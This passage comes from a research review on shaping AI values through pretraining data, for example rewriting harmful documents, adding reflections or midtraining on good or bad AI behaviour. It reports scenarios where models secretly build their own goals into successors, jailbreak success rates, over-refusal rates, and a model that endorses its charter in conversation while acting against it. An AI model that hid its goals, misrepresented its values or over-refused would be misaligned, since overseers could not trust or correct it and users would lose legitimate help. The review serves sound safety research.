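| Improved form | N = 31% | V = 28% |

Suppose that deletion with refill gives an attack success rate of 39%. In a study with only the original, deleted and value-rewritten versions, value rewriting would lower the rate by 12 points compared with the original text and by 11 points compared with deletion. Better form alone accounts for 9 of the 12 points, and correcting the values lowers the rate by only 3 points in improved text and 2 in the original style. The study's figures would be correct, but they would look like stronger evidence for native alignment than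 they are.

The last two numbers also give the interaction, which measures whether corrected values have a different effect in improved text:

interaction = (V − N) − (E − O) = −3 − (−2) = −1

Here the interaction is small, so form and values act almost independently. Suppose instead that the original text, the neutral rewrite and the style-preserving edit all gave 40%, and only the full value rewrite gave 28%. The interaction would be −12. Neither change would work alone, perhaps because a model learns little from a moral point in a garbled page. The gain therefore couldn't be divided between form and values.

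The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. If better form and corrected values each halve the attack success rate, the rate might be 40% with neither change, 20% with either one alone, and 10% with both. The interaction is then +10 percentage points on an additive scale, but there is none on a ratio scale. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

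### What to hold equal

The five models should differ only in the treatment of the flagged documents, but rewrites are often shorter than their sources, so researchers can't keep everything else equal. Suppose that rewriting shrinks 10 billion tokens of flagged text to 8.6 billion, the reduction that Liang and colleagues reported, and that the rewriter and the model in training each have 1.7 billion parameters. By Roberts and colleagues' formula, rewriting a token then takes two-thirds as much compute as training on it.

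| Held equal | Original text | Rewritten text | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 10B tokens | 8.6B tokens | The rewrite model trains on 14% fewer tokens |
| Training tokens | 10B tokens | 10B tokens | The rewrite model needs 16% more documents, or some repetition |
| Total compute, including rewriting | 14.3B tokens | 8.6B tokens | The original-text model trains on two-thirds more tokens |

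A developer deciding whether to pay for rewriting should compare models at equal total compute. To isolate the effect of corrected values, a study should compare models trained on the value rewrite with models trained on the neutral rewrite. Both rewrites come from the same documents and the same rewriter, so instructions to keep them to the same length can make documents, tokens and compute nearly equal at once.

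Researchers can also match the tokens that carry loss (those whose prediction errors change the model). Minder and colleagues created a filtered model by leaving the harmful documents in the training batches but ignoring the model's errors on them. The filtered and unfiltered runs therefore processed the same batches in the same order, which removes any effect of shuffling the data, but the filtered model learned from 5.5% fewer tokens. A refill would make up the difference, but with text that the other models never see.

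### When few documents are harmful

Most web text contains nothing to correct, which makes the effect of corrected values hard to detect. In Minder and colleagues' 500-billion-token corpus, the SafeLM classifier flagged documents containing 5.5% of the tokens, but many of these documents were false alarms. When they had a stronger model check 975 documents with the classifier's worst score, it rated only 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign. Typical false alarms included chemical safety sheets, source code and domain ownership records.

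If a third of the flagged tokens were really harmful, a value rewrite would correct less than 2% of the corpus. A neutral rewrite of every page would improve the form of the whole corpus, so comparing the two would strongly favor form. Restricting both rewrites to the flagged documents gives form and values a similar chance to affect the results.

Researchers can also raise the share of harmful text, as Li and colleagues did with 4chan posts, and test several shares. A real effect of corrected values should usually grow with the number of corrected documents. But an effect measured at 25% harmful text may be too small to notice at 2%, so at least one mix should resemble the ordinary web.

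### How many runs, and which outcomes

Scores vary from one training run to the next. If the standard deviation between runs is *s* and each version has *n* runs, then

standard error of a difference between two versions = *s* × √(2/*n*)

standard error of the interaction = *s* × √(4/*n*)

The interaction is harder to measure because it combines four averages. In the invented example, suppose that *s* is 1.5 points and each version has three runs. The 3-point effect of corrected values is then about 2.4 times its standard error, which is suggestive, but the 1-point interaction is only about 0.6 times its standard error. Raising that ratio to 2 would take 36 runs of each version, or 144 models.

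Few developers can afford to repeat large training runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a study of training on synthetic data before ordinary text, used single runs for its main experiments because the 3-billion-parameter models alone required about 1.07 trillion tokens. When it repeated one comparison with three random seeds, the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while large gains on other tests stayed positive. When Yu and colleagues repeated the training of their smallest models, ReScraper's worst run still beat UltraX's best. FinePhrase's gains were also far larger than the variation between seeds, but an effect of corrected values might not be.

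A test of values also has to measure capability and over-refusal. Suppose the neutral-rewrite model in the invented example refused 9% of harmless requests and the value-rewrite model refused 14%. The value-rewrite model's 3-point lower attack success could then be due to it refusing more of everything. Over-refusal also depends on post-training, which should therefore be identical for all five models. Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, the resulting model refused 17.3%, but its attack success rate was higher.

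### A small pretraining test

One study has compared rewriting with deletion by pretraining small models from scratch. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, used a corpus of about 100 million words, including children's books, subtitles and transcribed speech. Their models resemble BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words. Classifiers labelled 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful, and the researchers made three versions of the corpus:

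- Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the toxic sentences, and the researchers discarded the few that it could not detoxify.
- They deleted all the toxic sentences.
- They deleted an equal number of non-toxic sentences, as a control.

All the models trained for the same number of steps. Rewriting slightly improved performance on language tests but reduced bias surprisingly little. Deleting toxic sentences reduced bias significantly but slightly harmed performance. The control, which also made the corpus smaller, harmed performance equally but reduced bias less, so the smaller corpus doesn't fully explain why deleting toxic sentences reduced bias.

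Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriter may have brought its own style and biases into the corpus. A neutral rewrite of the same sentences would have tested this. The prompt may also be a cause, because it required the rewriter to make each sentence non-toxic "without changing its meaning", which is impossible when the meaning is a stereotype. A model may learn as much bias from a stereotype that is worded politely. The tests measured whether models preferred stereotypical sentences, not whether they would insult anyone or comply with a harmful request.

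### Correct, Don't Delete

The experiment closest to the five-version design uses fine-tuning. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful text starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with the same number of ordinary chat examples. Training changed only a very small add-on to one layer.

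Epifano randomly selected 10%, 25% or 50% of the bad examples, then treated the same selection in different ways and left the rest unchanged. To correct an example, a rewriter answered the same question accurately and safely, keeping the original's tone and format and staying within 25% of its length. To paraphrase one, it changed the wording but kept every claim, including the false ones.

Each model answered 56 open questions 20 times. A judge model counted a coherent answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 out of 100. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, averaged over three training runs.

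| Treatment of the chosen examples | 10% treated | 25% treated | 50% treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 28.4% | 26.8% | 26.3% |
| Paraphrase, keeping the bad advice | 29.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Delete, then add correct answers to new medical questions | Not tested | 23.1% | Not tested |
| Correct | 24.8% | 19.5% | 14.1% |

With no treatment, the rate was 28.5%. Deleting half of the bad examples lowered it by only 2.2 points, while correcting them halved it. The advantage of correction over deletion grew from 3.6 points to 7.3 and then 12.3, although the 3.6-point difference could be due to chance. Correction also beat deletion when Epifano used a different model, Gemma 4 12B, and when he used risky financial advice instead of medical advice.

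#### How much came from the corrected content?

The paraphrases gave 29.6%, compared with 28.5% for untouched examples. This difference could be due to chance, so new wording alone brought no clear benefit. Correcting the same share of examples gave 24.8%, 4.8 points lower than paraphrasing them. This 4.8-point difference is the nearest equivalent to V − N, but Epifano's main tests compare paraphrases only with untouched data, and three runs leave a lot of uncertainty.

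The paraphrases are also weak evidence about messy web text. GPT-4o wrote the original bad advice, so the text was already fluent and paraphrasing could do little to improve its form. A forum post full of spelling mistakes and advertisements leaves much more room for improvement.

The deletion models also had a disadvantage, because nothing replaced the deleted examples. They trained for as many steps as the others, so they repeated the remaining examples. After Epifano deleted half of the bad examples, a third of the remaining data was bad advice, compared with a quarter after correction. Some of the 12.3-point gap could come from that difference.

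His experiments with 25% of the bad examples help to separate these effects, because several of them replaced the deleted examples with new ones:

| Replacement for the deleted examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 26.8% |
| Human answers about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets | 26.3% |
| A rewriter's answers to the same everyday questions, with a neutral instruction | 21.8% |
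| Correct answers to new medical questions | 23.1% |
| Corrected answers to the original medical questions | 19.5% |

Adding human answers on unrelated subjects made almost no difference, so the higher share of bad advice after deletion probably explains little of the gap. Adding correct answers to new medical questions produced about half the benefit of correction. The other half seems to come from answering the same questions correctly, but this result was less consistent when Epifano repeated the comparison with three more runs.

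The rate was 4.5 points lower with the rewriter's answers to everyday questions than with human answers, though only two of the three judge models found a clear difference. The rewriter had not been asked for safer values, and everyday questions, such as those about bicycles, rarely involve values. The gain could come from the rewriter's careful tone, more accurate content or greater similarity to a chatbot's answers. If the effect is real, someone comparing human text with value rewrites could mistake it for an effect of corrected values.

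Epifano also had the rewriter answer the everyday questions as a careful, honest and harm-avoiding assistant. This lowered the rate by 0.85 points compared with the neutral instruction, which he did not consider a meaningful difference. The same rewriter wrote both sets of answers, so this comparison holds form nearly constant. But the questions were harmless, so there were few bad values to correct.

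#### What the other measurements add

Correction also led to better medical answers than deletion. On 200 questions held back from training, a judge rated the answers 12.9 points out of 100 higher when 25% of the examples were corrected rather than deleted, and 26.1 points higher when 50% were. Scores on standard medical exams barely reflected the damage from the bad advice or its repair. In a check of 17 fine-tuned models, average accuracy on each group of multiple-choice tests stayed within a point of the original model's. But a judge gave the original model's written answers 93 out of 100, and those of models trained on the untouched mixture only 36 to 40.

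Epifano also tried repairing models after they had learned the bad advice. A short round of further training on corrected versions of those answers lowered the misalignment rate from 28.5% to 2.4%. Correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%, so correcting the examples that had caused the damage brought almost no extra benefit at that stage. Training on ordinary chat lowered the rate to 14.9%.

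### Rewriting influential examples

Epifano's main experiment corrected a random selection of bad examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead selected examples by their estimated influence on a behaviour. An influence score estimates how the behaviour would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. Earlier studies had found that using these scores to delete harmful examples or give helpful ones more weight often works no better than choosing examples at random.

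Luo and colleagues studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 examples. They took 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data, from each end of the influence ranking and deleted them, doubled their weight, or replaced their answers with ones that either declined to help or agreed to comply. They kept the order of the data fixed and applied the same changes to random examples as a control.

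Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had weak, inconsistent effects and sometimes moved the behaviour the wrong way. Rewriting moved it in the intended direction, and rewriting 5% of the data had a larger effect than rewriting 1.25%. The 7-billion-parameter model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 47% to 50% after random examples were rewritten, and to 60% or 63% after influential ones were. The model also declined more questions that it should have answered, so the share of its abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 71% or 68%.

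Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives three of their scores, and on each a higher score means better behaviour. The examples in both rewriting rows come from the helpful end of the ranking.

| Treatment | Harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | Harmless requests (WildJailbreak) | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.644 | 0.516 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.880 | 0.764 | 0.252 |
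| Rewrite as compliance | 0.334 | 0.288 | 0.252 |

The evidence that greater safety led to over-refusal is mixed. Luo and colleagues infer this from a drop in the score on XSTest, which checks for exaggerated refusals. But the score fell just as far when the new answers taught compliance, and rewriting answers as refusals improved the score on WildJailbreak's harmless requests. A pretraining study would need more than one measure of over-refusal.

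The new answers were short stock sentences, so rewriting changed each example's form as well as the behaviour it taught. There was no neutral rewrite to separate these effects, but comparing rewrites that taught opposite behaviours partly does so. Refusals and compliant answers were both stock sentences attached to the same prompts, so the difference between 0.880 and 0.334 must come mostly from their content.

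The two fine-tuning studies give conflicting evidence on whether influence scores are a good way to choose what to rewrite. Epifano found that 25.1% of answers were misaligned after correcting the 685 examples with the highest influence scores, about the same as after correcting 685 random examples (25.7%). The rate was 22.3% after correcting the 685 examples that a judge model rated most harmful, and those ratings cost only a few dollars. His influence scores may have had a poor target, since they were based on 71 misaligned answers, 67 of which were replies to a single question about gender roles.

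### What carries over to pretraining

Epifano's controls carry over to pretraining better than the numerical results do. A pretraining study can use the same controls by treating a fixed set of documents in several ways, paraphrasing them without correcting them, replacing any deleted data, and repeating each run.

Epifano's models, however, already knew a good deal of medicine and behaved as assistants. The bad advice changed how they used what they knew, and a few corrections could reverse that change. A model in pretraining does not yet have that knowledge or those habits. Half of Epifano's data was bad advice, and he knew exactly which half, whereas harmful web pages are rare and classifiers often misidentify them. Post-training could also remove or enlarge a difference between two base models.

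Even the ranking of the treatments may not carry over, because deletion worked better than rewriting in Trhlik and colleagues' small models and in the invented medical world of *Beyond Safe Data*. But those studies tested the treatments on rude sentences and dangerous facts, not false advice.

A test could use less compute by repeating only part of pretraining. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a saved copy of a partly trained model. Researchers edit selected documents in the next batch of data, repeat that stretch of training and compare the result with the unedited run. The paper uses this method to study factual knowledge and gender bias, but researchers could also use it to train copies of one saved model on all five versions of a corpus. Because the saved model would already have trained on unedited text, the test would show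 only the effect of introducing corrected values partway through pretraining.

Training from scratch avoids that problem and takes little compute for very small models. Each model that Trhlik and colleagues trained took about 30 GPU-hours, so ten runs of all five versions would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, plus the compute for rewriting. But such models can't hold a conversation, so the experiment could measure bias but not over-refusal or compliance with harmful requests.

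## Do values learned in pretraining survive later training?

The case for native alignment combines three claims: that changing the pretraining text changes a model's values, that the change outlasts post-training, and that the same text has more effect early in pretraining than near the end. Researchers have good evidence that pretraining text can shift values. Whether the shift lasts depends heavily on the later training, and whether text has more effect early depends on what researchers measure.

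Many arguments for teaching values early are based on the fragility of fine-tuned behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Ji and colleagues, who found that further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining was far more robust. But a model learns most of its behaviour from a vast amount of consistent text, and values learned from a few billion tokens scattered through a web corpus might not last as well.

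### Marking sentences as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues ran an early test in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They used a classifier to score the toxicity of every sentence in 3.3 billion tokens of text, then pretrained models with 124 million parameters on that text. The method that worked best put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, based on its score. The model still learned from toxic sentences, but it also learned that they followed the bad marker, and the researchers started its output with the good one. On a scale from 0 to 1, its text had an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

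Other models had ordinary pretraining and were then fine-tuned with the markers on 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens. They remained more toxic than models trained with the markers from the start. Korbak and colleagues concluded that teaching good behaviour from the start works better than teaching a model to unlearn bad behaviour. However, the fine-tuned models saw at most half as many marked tokens, so the difference could come from the amount of feedback as well as its timing. Like SafeLM's harm tags, the markers left the wording of the corpus unchanged.

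### Adding documents about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on about 50 billion more tokens in midtraining, the last part of pretraining, when developers mix in selected data.

One model trained on ordinary text. Another trained on text filtered with a word list, which removed documents about AI or hostile non-human minds (about 9% of the corpus). Other documents were repeated to replace them. The last two models trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving badly.

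The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either build in the developers' goals or secretly build in its own. The questions were in two sets, and the synthetic documents covered the situations in only one of them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
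|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is strong evidence that pretraining text can shift a model's choices. The documents added for the two models had the same formats and differed mainly in how the AI behaved, so the difference between the models' results (51% and 9%) must come mostly from the content. However, the models chose between two printed actions, which is very different from acting, and the researchers trained each model only once.

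All four models then went through the same post-training, with about 2 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Under a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model pretrained with documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. The gap was 25 points, down from 36 before post-training, so about 70% of it remained. The researchers did not try reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which has become common.

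Post-training unexpectedly caused a slight increase in misalignment in the model pretrained with documents about well-behaved AI, possibly because the post-training examples dealt with misuse by people rather than AI systems seeking power. After post-training, the model pretrained with documents about badly behaved AI behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. This resembles the result with 4chan posts, where bad examples in pretraining made a model easier to correct.

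The claim for native alignment is different, however, because it would rewrite the web text that a model already trains on. *Alignment Pretraining* added new lessons without rewriting any existing text, as SafeLM's developers did with refusal dialogues and moral education. Its lessons were about AI assistants, and it then tested the models in that role. Removing the slur from a post about copper pipe would not give a model an example of an AI assistant to follow.

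### Adding reflections to web pages

Minder and colleagues stayed closer to the original web text. In Synthetic Persona Pretraining, a language model writes first-person comments on documents, following a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, dignity and power. The comments, called reflections, average 53 tokens. Each appears at a random point in its document, preceded by a marker for the assistant, and the original text then continues unchanged.

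In the forum post about copper pipe, a reflection might follow the insult:

> One plumber's mistake tells me nothing about immigrants. I would judge tradespeople by their own work.

The model that writes the reflection is given only the text before the insertion point. If the reflection were inserted after the first sentence, it would discuss pipes and not the insult. The model in training also can't use the reflection to predict the rest of the post, so it learns the same thing from the post as it would without the reflection.

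The reflections went into every document that the SafeLM classifier scored 3 or higher and into an equal amount of other text, about 10% of documents in total. Reflections made up 0.55% of the training tokens, but writing 51 million of them took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as pretraining one of the larger models.

#### Five ways to train the same model

The main experiment compared five models with 3 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens.

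| Model | Harmful documents | Reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Kept | None |
| Filtered | Present, but the model does not learn from them | None |
| Early | Kept | Throughout pretraining |
| Late | Kept | In midtraining only |
| Early and late | Kept | Throughout, then again in midtraining |

Comparing early with late insertion is difficult because a late start usually means less text. Minder and colleagues avoided this by bringing the annotated documents back in midtraining for the late model and counting its prediction errors only on the reflections, so the early and late models learned from exactly the same tokens. The late model's last stage had almost three times as many training steps as an ordinary one, so the match isn't perfect, but the extra steps should favour the late model, if either.

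The researchers gave the models identical post-training, then tested them in three ways. The first test had 678 scenarios, each with four possible actions, only one of which followed the constitution. The second used moral dilemmas from an existing dataset, such as whether an AI should report faked results from a drug trial. The third used eight sets of harmful requests, many of them jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

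Early reflections had a clear effect on the first two tests. The early model chose the action that followed the constitution 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the baseline. In the dilemmas, it chose a risky action 18 points less often than the baseline and 19 points less often than the late model. The late model trained on the same reflections but did no better than the baseline in the dilemmas.

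On harmful requests, however, late reflections worked at least as well as early ones, and all three models with reflections were safer than the two without. All five models refused harmless requests at similar rates, so the safer models weren't just refusing more of everything.

Filtering brought no comparable benefit. The filtered model did not make better choices in the dilemmas, and its priorities resembled the baseline's. Both ranked learning and creativity first, while the models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest. This is a weak test of deletion, though, because most of the documents the classifier flagged were probably harmless.

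#### How firm is the advantage of starting early?

The advantage of early reflections over late ones grew with scale. It was about 4 points on the dilemmas with 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, compared with 19 points in the larger experiment. That could mean small experiments underestimate the benefit of starting early. But the comparison covers only two scales, with one run of each model, and the reported error margins account for the choice of test questions, not chance differences between training runs.

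The project's first results are a reason for caution. In an earlier post about the smaller models, Minder and colleagues reported that early reflections gave the best resistance to jailbreaks. A reader pointed out that the lead over late reflections came mainly from one set of prompts, on which attacks succeeded 6% of the time against the late model and never against the early one. The researchers agreed that some error margins overlapped and that the tests were too easy to separate the models well. With harder tests and larger models, the early model lost its lead on jailbreaks but showed a different advantage on the dilemmas.

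### What the reflections had to contain

In the smaller models, Minder and colleagues also changed the reflections one feature at a time. The most useful control replaced them with short summaries of the documents. A summary is also fluent text from a language model, but it expresses no values. The model trained with summaries scored close to the baseline on the constitution test, although it resisted jailbreaks slightly better. So the reflections' gain on the constitution test didn't come just from adding clean synthetic text to web pages.

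This pretraining study comes closer than any other to comparing value rewrites with value-neutral ones. But partial effects would have been hard to detect at this scale, because the baseline scored 26% and the model with early reflections scored 37% on a test where guessing would give 25%. The researchers also trained only one model with summaries.

The result is harder to interpret because control reflections written in the third person also left the score close to the baseline. They commented on values too, so value content was not enough by itself. The first-person reflections may have worked partly because they resembled the post-training answers, which were also in the first person, much as question-answer rewrites help with question-answer tests.

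In the remaining control, the model learned from the reflections but not from the harmful documents around them. Its constitution score again stayed close to the baseline, so the model may need to learn from both. If that result holds at larger scales, it is a problem for value rewriting, which replaces the harmful text.

SafeLM, whose developers rewrote harmful documents, resisted attacks better than any of the small models with reflections. But it refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice their rate, and had the lowest score on the constitution test. More attacks succeeded after Minder and colleagues replaced its post-training with their own, so some of its safety came from post-training rather than its rewritten pretraining data. SafeLM also trained on about ten times as much text as the small models, so these results don't cleanly compare rewriting with reflections.

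### Post-training can bring values out or hide them

Before post-training, the larger models with and without reflections were hard to tell apart. The researchers measured the base models with a different prompt, so the results below can be compared only within each row, not between rows.

| Test | Baseline | Early reflections | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution test, before post-training | 49.3% | 52.1% | 2.8 points |
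| Constitution test, after post-training | 55.2% | 66.7% | 11.5 points |
| Risky choices in dilemmas, before post-training | Not stated | Not stated | 2.8 points |
| Risky choices in dilemmas, after post-training | Not stated | Not stated | 18.2 points |

The difference of 2.8 points on the constitution test could easily be due to chance. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the gap was large at first and post-training reduced it. Here, almost all of the gap appeared during post-training, so "survival" is a poor description of this result. The reflections seem to have prepared the model to learn more from post-training.

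That post-training was unusual because the language model that had written the reflections also wrote the 300,000 answers, using the same constitution and first-person style. Minder and colleagues call the effect "persona binding", because the matching answers attach the character in the reflections to the assistant. When they used the original answers to the same prompts instead, the special benefit of early reflections on the dilemmas disappeared, and the average success rate of attacks on the model with both early and late reflections rose from 12% to 39%.

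A developer who added reflections to pretraining and then used ordinary chat data might therefore see little benefit. The amount of safety data mattered less than its style. When the researchers varied the share of safety prompts from 0% to 60%, the early models still scored higher on both value tests.

Some information reached the finished assistant from pretraining alone. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts that would normally lead it to cite that article. The model with early reflections cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate, on average, and the baseline never cited them. The model could only have learned about those articles in pretraining, although citing an article isn't the same as following it.

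#### Further training on chemistry

Minder and colleagues tested how long the values last by training the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models scored lower on both value tests afterward, but those with early reflections stayed ahead. The models also became less able to answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to change how they scored the constitution test.

Refusals were much more fragile. Direct harmful requests succeeded about 2% of the time before the chemistry training and 20% to 60% of the time afterwards, depending on the model. Early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2% for every model and recovered most of the loss on the value tests. For a developer who controls the later training, this is much simpler than changing the pretraining corpus.

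The researchers also edited the models' weights to remove the internal direction that controls refusals, and they got a similar split. All the models became easy to attack, but those with early reflections still did best on the value tests. A model can evidently lose its habit of refusing while keeping much of its preference between listed actions.

Training on chemistry may also be a mild test, because chemistry has little to do with values. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that, in models that had learned compassion for animals in midtraining, later fine-tuning on code preserved alignment substantially better than fine-tuning on general helpfulness. One explanation is that related skills compete for the same internal representations. If so, the ordinary chat data in most post-training could weaken learned values more than chemistry data does.

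### When later training points the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of conflict in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading runs to ships' crews, and used midtraining to teach models one of two motives, either to follow a charter that shares out the work, for example by preferring crews with fewer runs that year, or to choose the cheapest crew. The largest model had about 110 billion parameters and trained on 190 million tokens about its motive.

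The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. In later tests where the motives conflicted, the model with the charter followed it 90% of the time because of its midtraining.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones in which the right answer was the cheapest crew instead of the one the charter required. After this, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse test, a model that had learned to minimise cost went from choosing the cheapest crew 92% of the time to 46%.

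This result is less surprising given that those 164 examples were the only ones that showed which motive the trainers wanted. But real post-training data has many small inconsistencies, and if a few examples can outweigh 190 million tokens, a developer can't rely on midtraining to make up for mistakes in post-training. The experiment doesn't show whether a motive learned throughout pretraining would be as easy to override.

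After the model switched to choosing the cheapest crew, it still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

The later training method also mattered in that experiment. Midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34% over a control after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues also cite mixed evidence from AI companies. In an OpenAI study, the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training, while in an Anthropic study, the effects of documents about a constitution could persist through reinforcement learning.

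Post-training on some rules also did little to make the model follow the others. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. On the two missing clauses, midtraining raised the largest model's score from 19% to 53%. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced midtraining documents that demonstrated these clauses with documents that described them. Examples of good conduct may therefore teach more than statements of principle. This matters for value rewriting because deleting an insult adds neither an example nor a statement of principle.

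### Is earlier better?

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* is the only one of these timing studies to use rewritten web documents. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when they added SafeLM's rewrites, refusal dialogues and moral education texts, with or without its harm tags. They added this material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until they added it, the models trained only on text that had been safe in its original form.

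When the models wrote answers in the ordinary way, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest results, both before and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school maths, starting at 20% was best. The base model was least safe when the material was never used, so this study also found that deletion alone worked poorly.

When models used the search procedure that avoids harm tags, starting at the beginning worked best on ordinary harmful requests. The researchers suggest that the model needs long practice to connect the tag reliably with harmful text. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activations also separated safe from unsafe text more accurately after an earlier start. But against automatically optimised attack strings, even models using the search procedure did better when the start was at 20% or 60%.

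Models that started earlier also saw more safety material, so the study doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. More material can't be the whole explanation, because models that started at 20% often did better than models that started at 0%. The study also tests the rewrites, refusals and moral education together rather than separately.

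The results disagree less once they are grouped by outcome.

| Study | Outcome | Best timing |
|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Choices in scenarios about AI | Throughout, but late was almost as good |
| Minder and colleagues | Choices in moral dilemmas | Throughout |
| Minder and colleagues | Resistance to harmful requests | Late, with or without early reflections |
| *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* | Resistance to harmful requests, ordinary answers | From 20% or 60% onwards |
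| *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* | Resistance to harmful requests, search using harm tags | From the start |

Starting early doesn't seem necessary for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, unless it needs to learn a special tag. Post-training teaches refusals directly, and Minder and colleagues suggest that recent training on reflections strengthens them. Post-training examples can't cover every moral dilemma, so a model's choices in new dilemmas may depend more on what it learned throughout pretraining.

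The result in *Alignment Pretraining* only partly fits this explanation. After post-training, a model trained on the added documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that trained on them only in the last billion tokens, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. Timing made little difference even though the test measured choices rather than refusals. This may be because the documents described many of the situations in the test, whereas the reflections in the other study were comments on unrelated web pages. Late training may be enough to teach a model what to do in situations like those it has seen, while early training may help more with unfamiliar ones. No one has tested this by varying both timing and familiarity in one experiment.

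In all three timing studies, the models that saw the added material early kept training on it until the end of pretraining. The studies therefore don't show whether values learned early would survive training on hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary web text alone.

A test of native alignment could add such a model to the five versions of the corpus. It would also need to compare value rewrites with neutral rewrites at least three times: after pretraining, after post-training, and after further training on something else. The later comparisons matter because most of the effect of reflections appeared only after post-training, and chemistry training easily weakened the finished assistants' refusals.

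## What can a rewriter lose, invent or leave in place?

A rewritten corpus can be worse than its source. The rewriter may remove expressions of doubt or features of dialect, add things the author never wrote, or improve the wording of a false claim without correcting it. The quality of the rewrites depends heavily on the model. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same instructions for rewriting 100,000 French medical web documents, then trained a medical language model on each set of rewrites. On a relative scale where 100 would mean the best result on every task, the original documents scored 50. Rewrites by the best model scored 98, but rewrites by two of the others scored 22 and 2.

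The instructions forbade invented medical facts, because medical models of this kind usually train on the same text, including any invented facts, several times. But the instructions also required the rewriters to replace names and addresses with invented ones.

### Lost doubts and lost dialects

A model asked to correct only the grammar can still change what a text argues. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the comparison, dropped the "perhaps" and added a condition.

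In embedding space, the students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. A shared shift is a bigger problem for pretraining than scattered mistakes, which partly cancel out over millions of documents. However, embeddings reflect style as well as meaning. The models also received an expert's comments on each essay's content, so those told to fix only grammar had mixed instructions.

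A rewriter can easily remove dialect because a text can keep its meaning without it. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) asked five small open models to make texts more professional and grammatical. In Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, the models removed 71.5% of politeness markers such as "kindly" and "Respected sir", 56.3% of distinctive grammar and 37.1% of distinctive vocabulary. Mistral-7B, the kind of model that WRAP used, lost the most markers but stayed closest to the original meaning, so a check on similarity of meaning would have rated it best. Asking the models to preserve cultural voice reduced the losses by 29%, although Mistral sometimes kept a word like "kindly" while weakening the deference it expressed.

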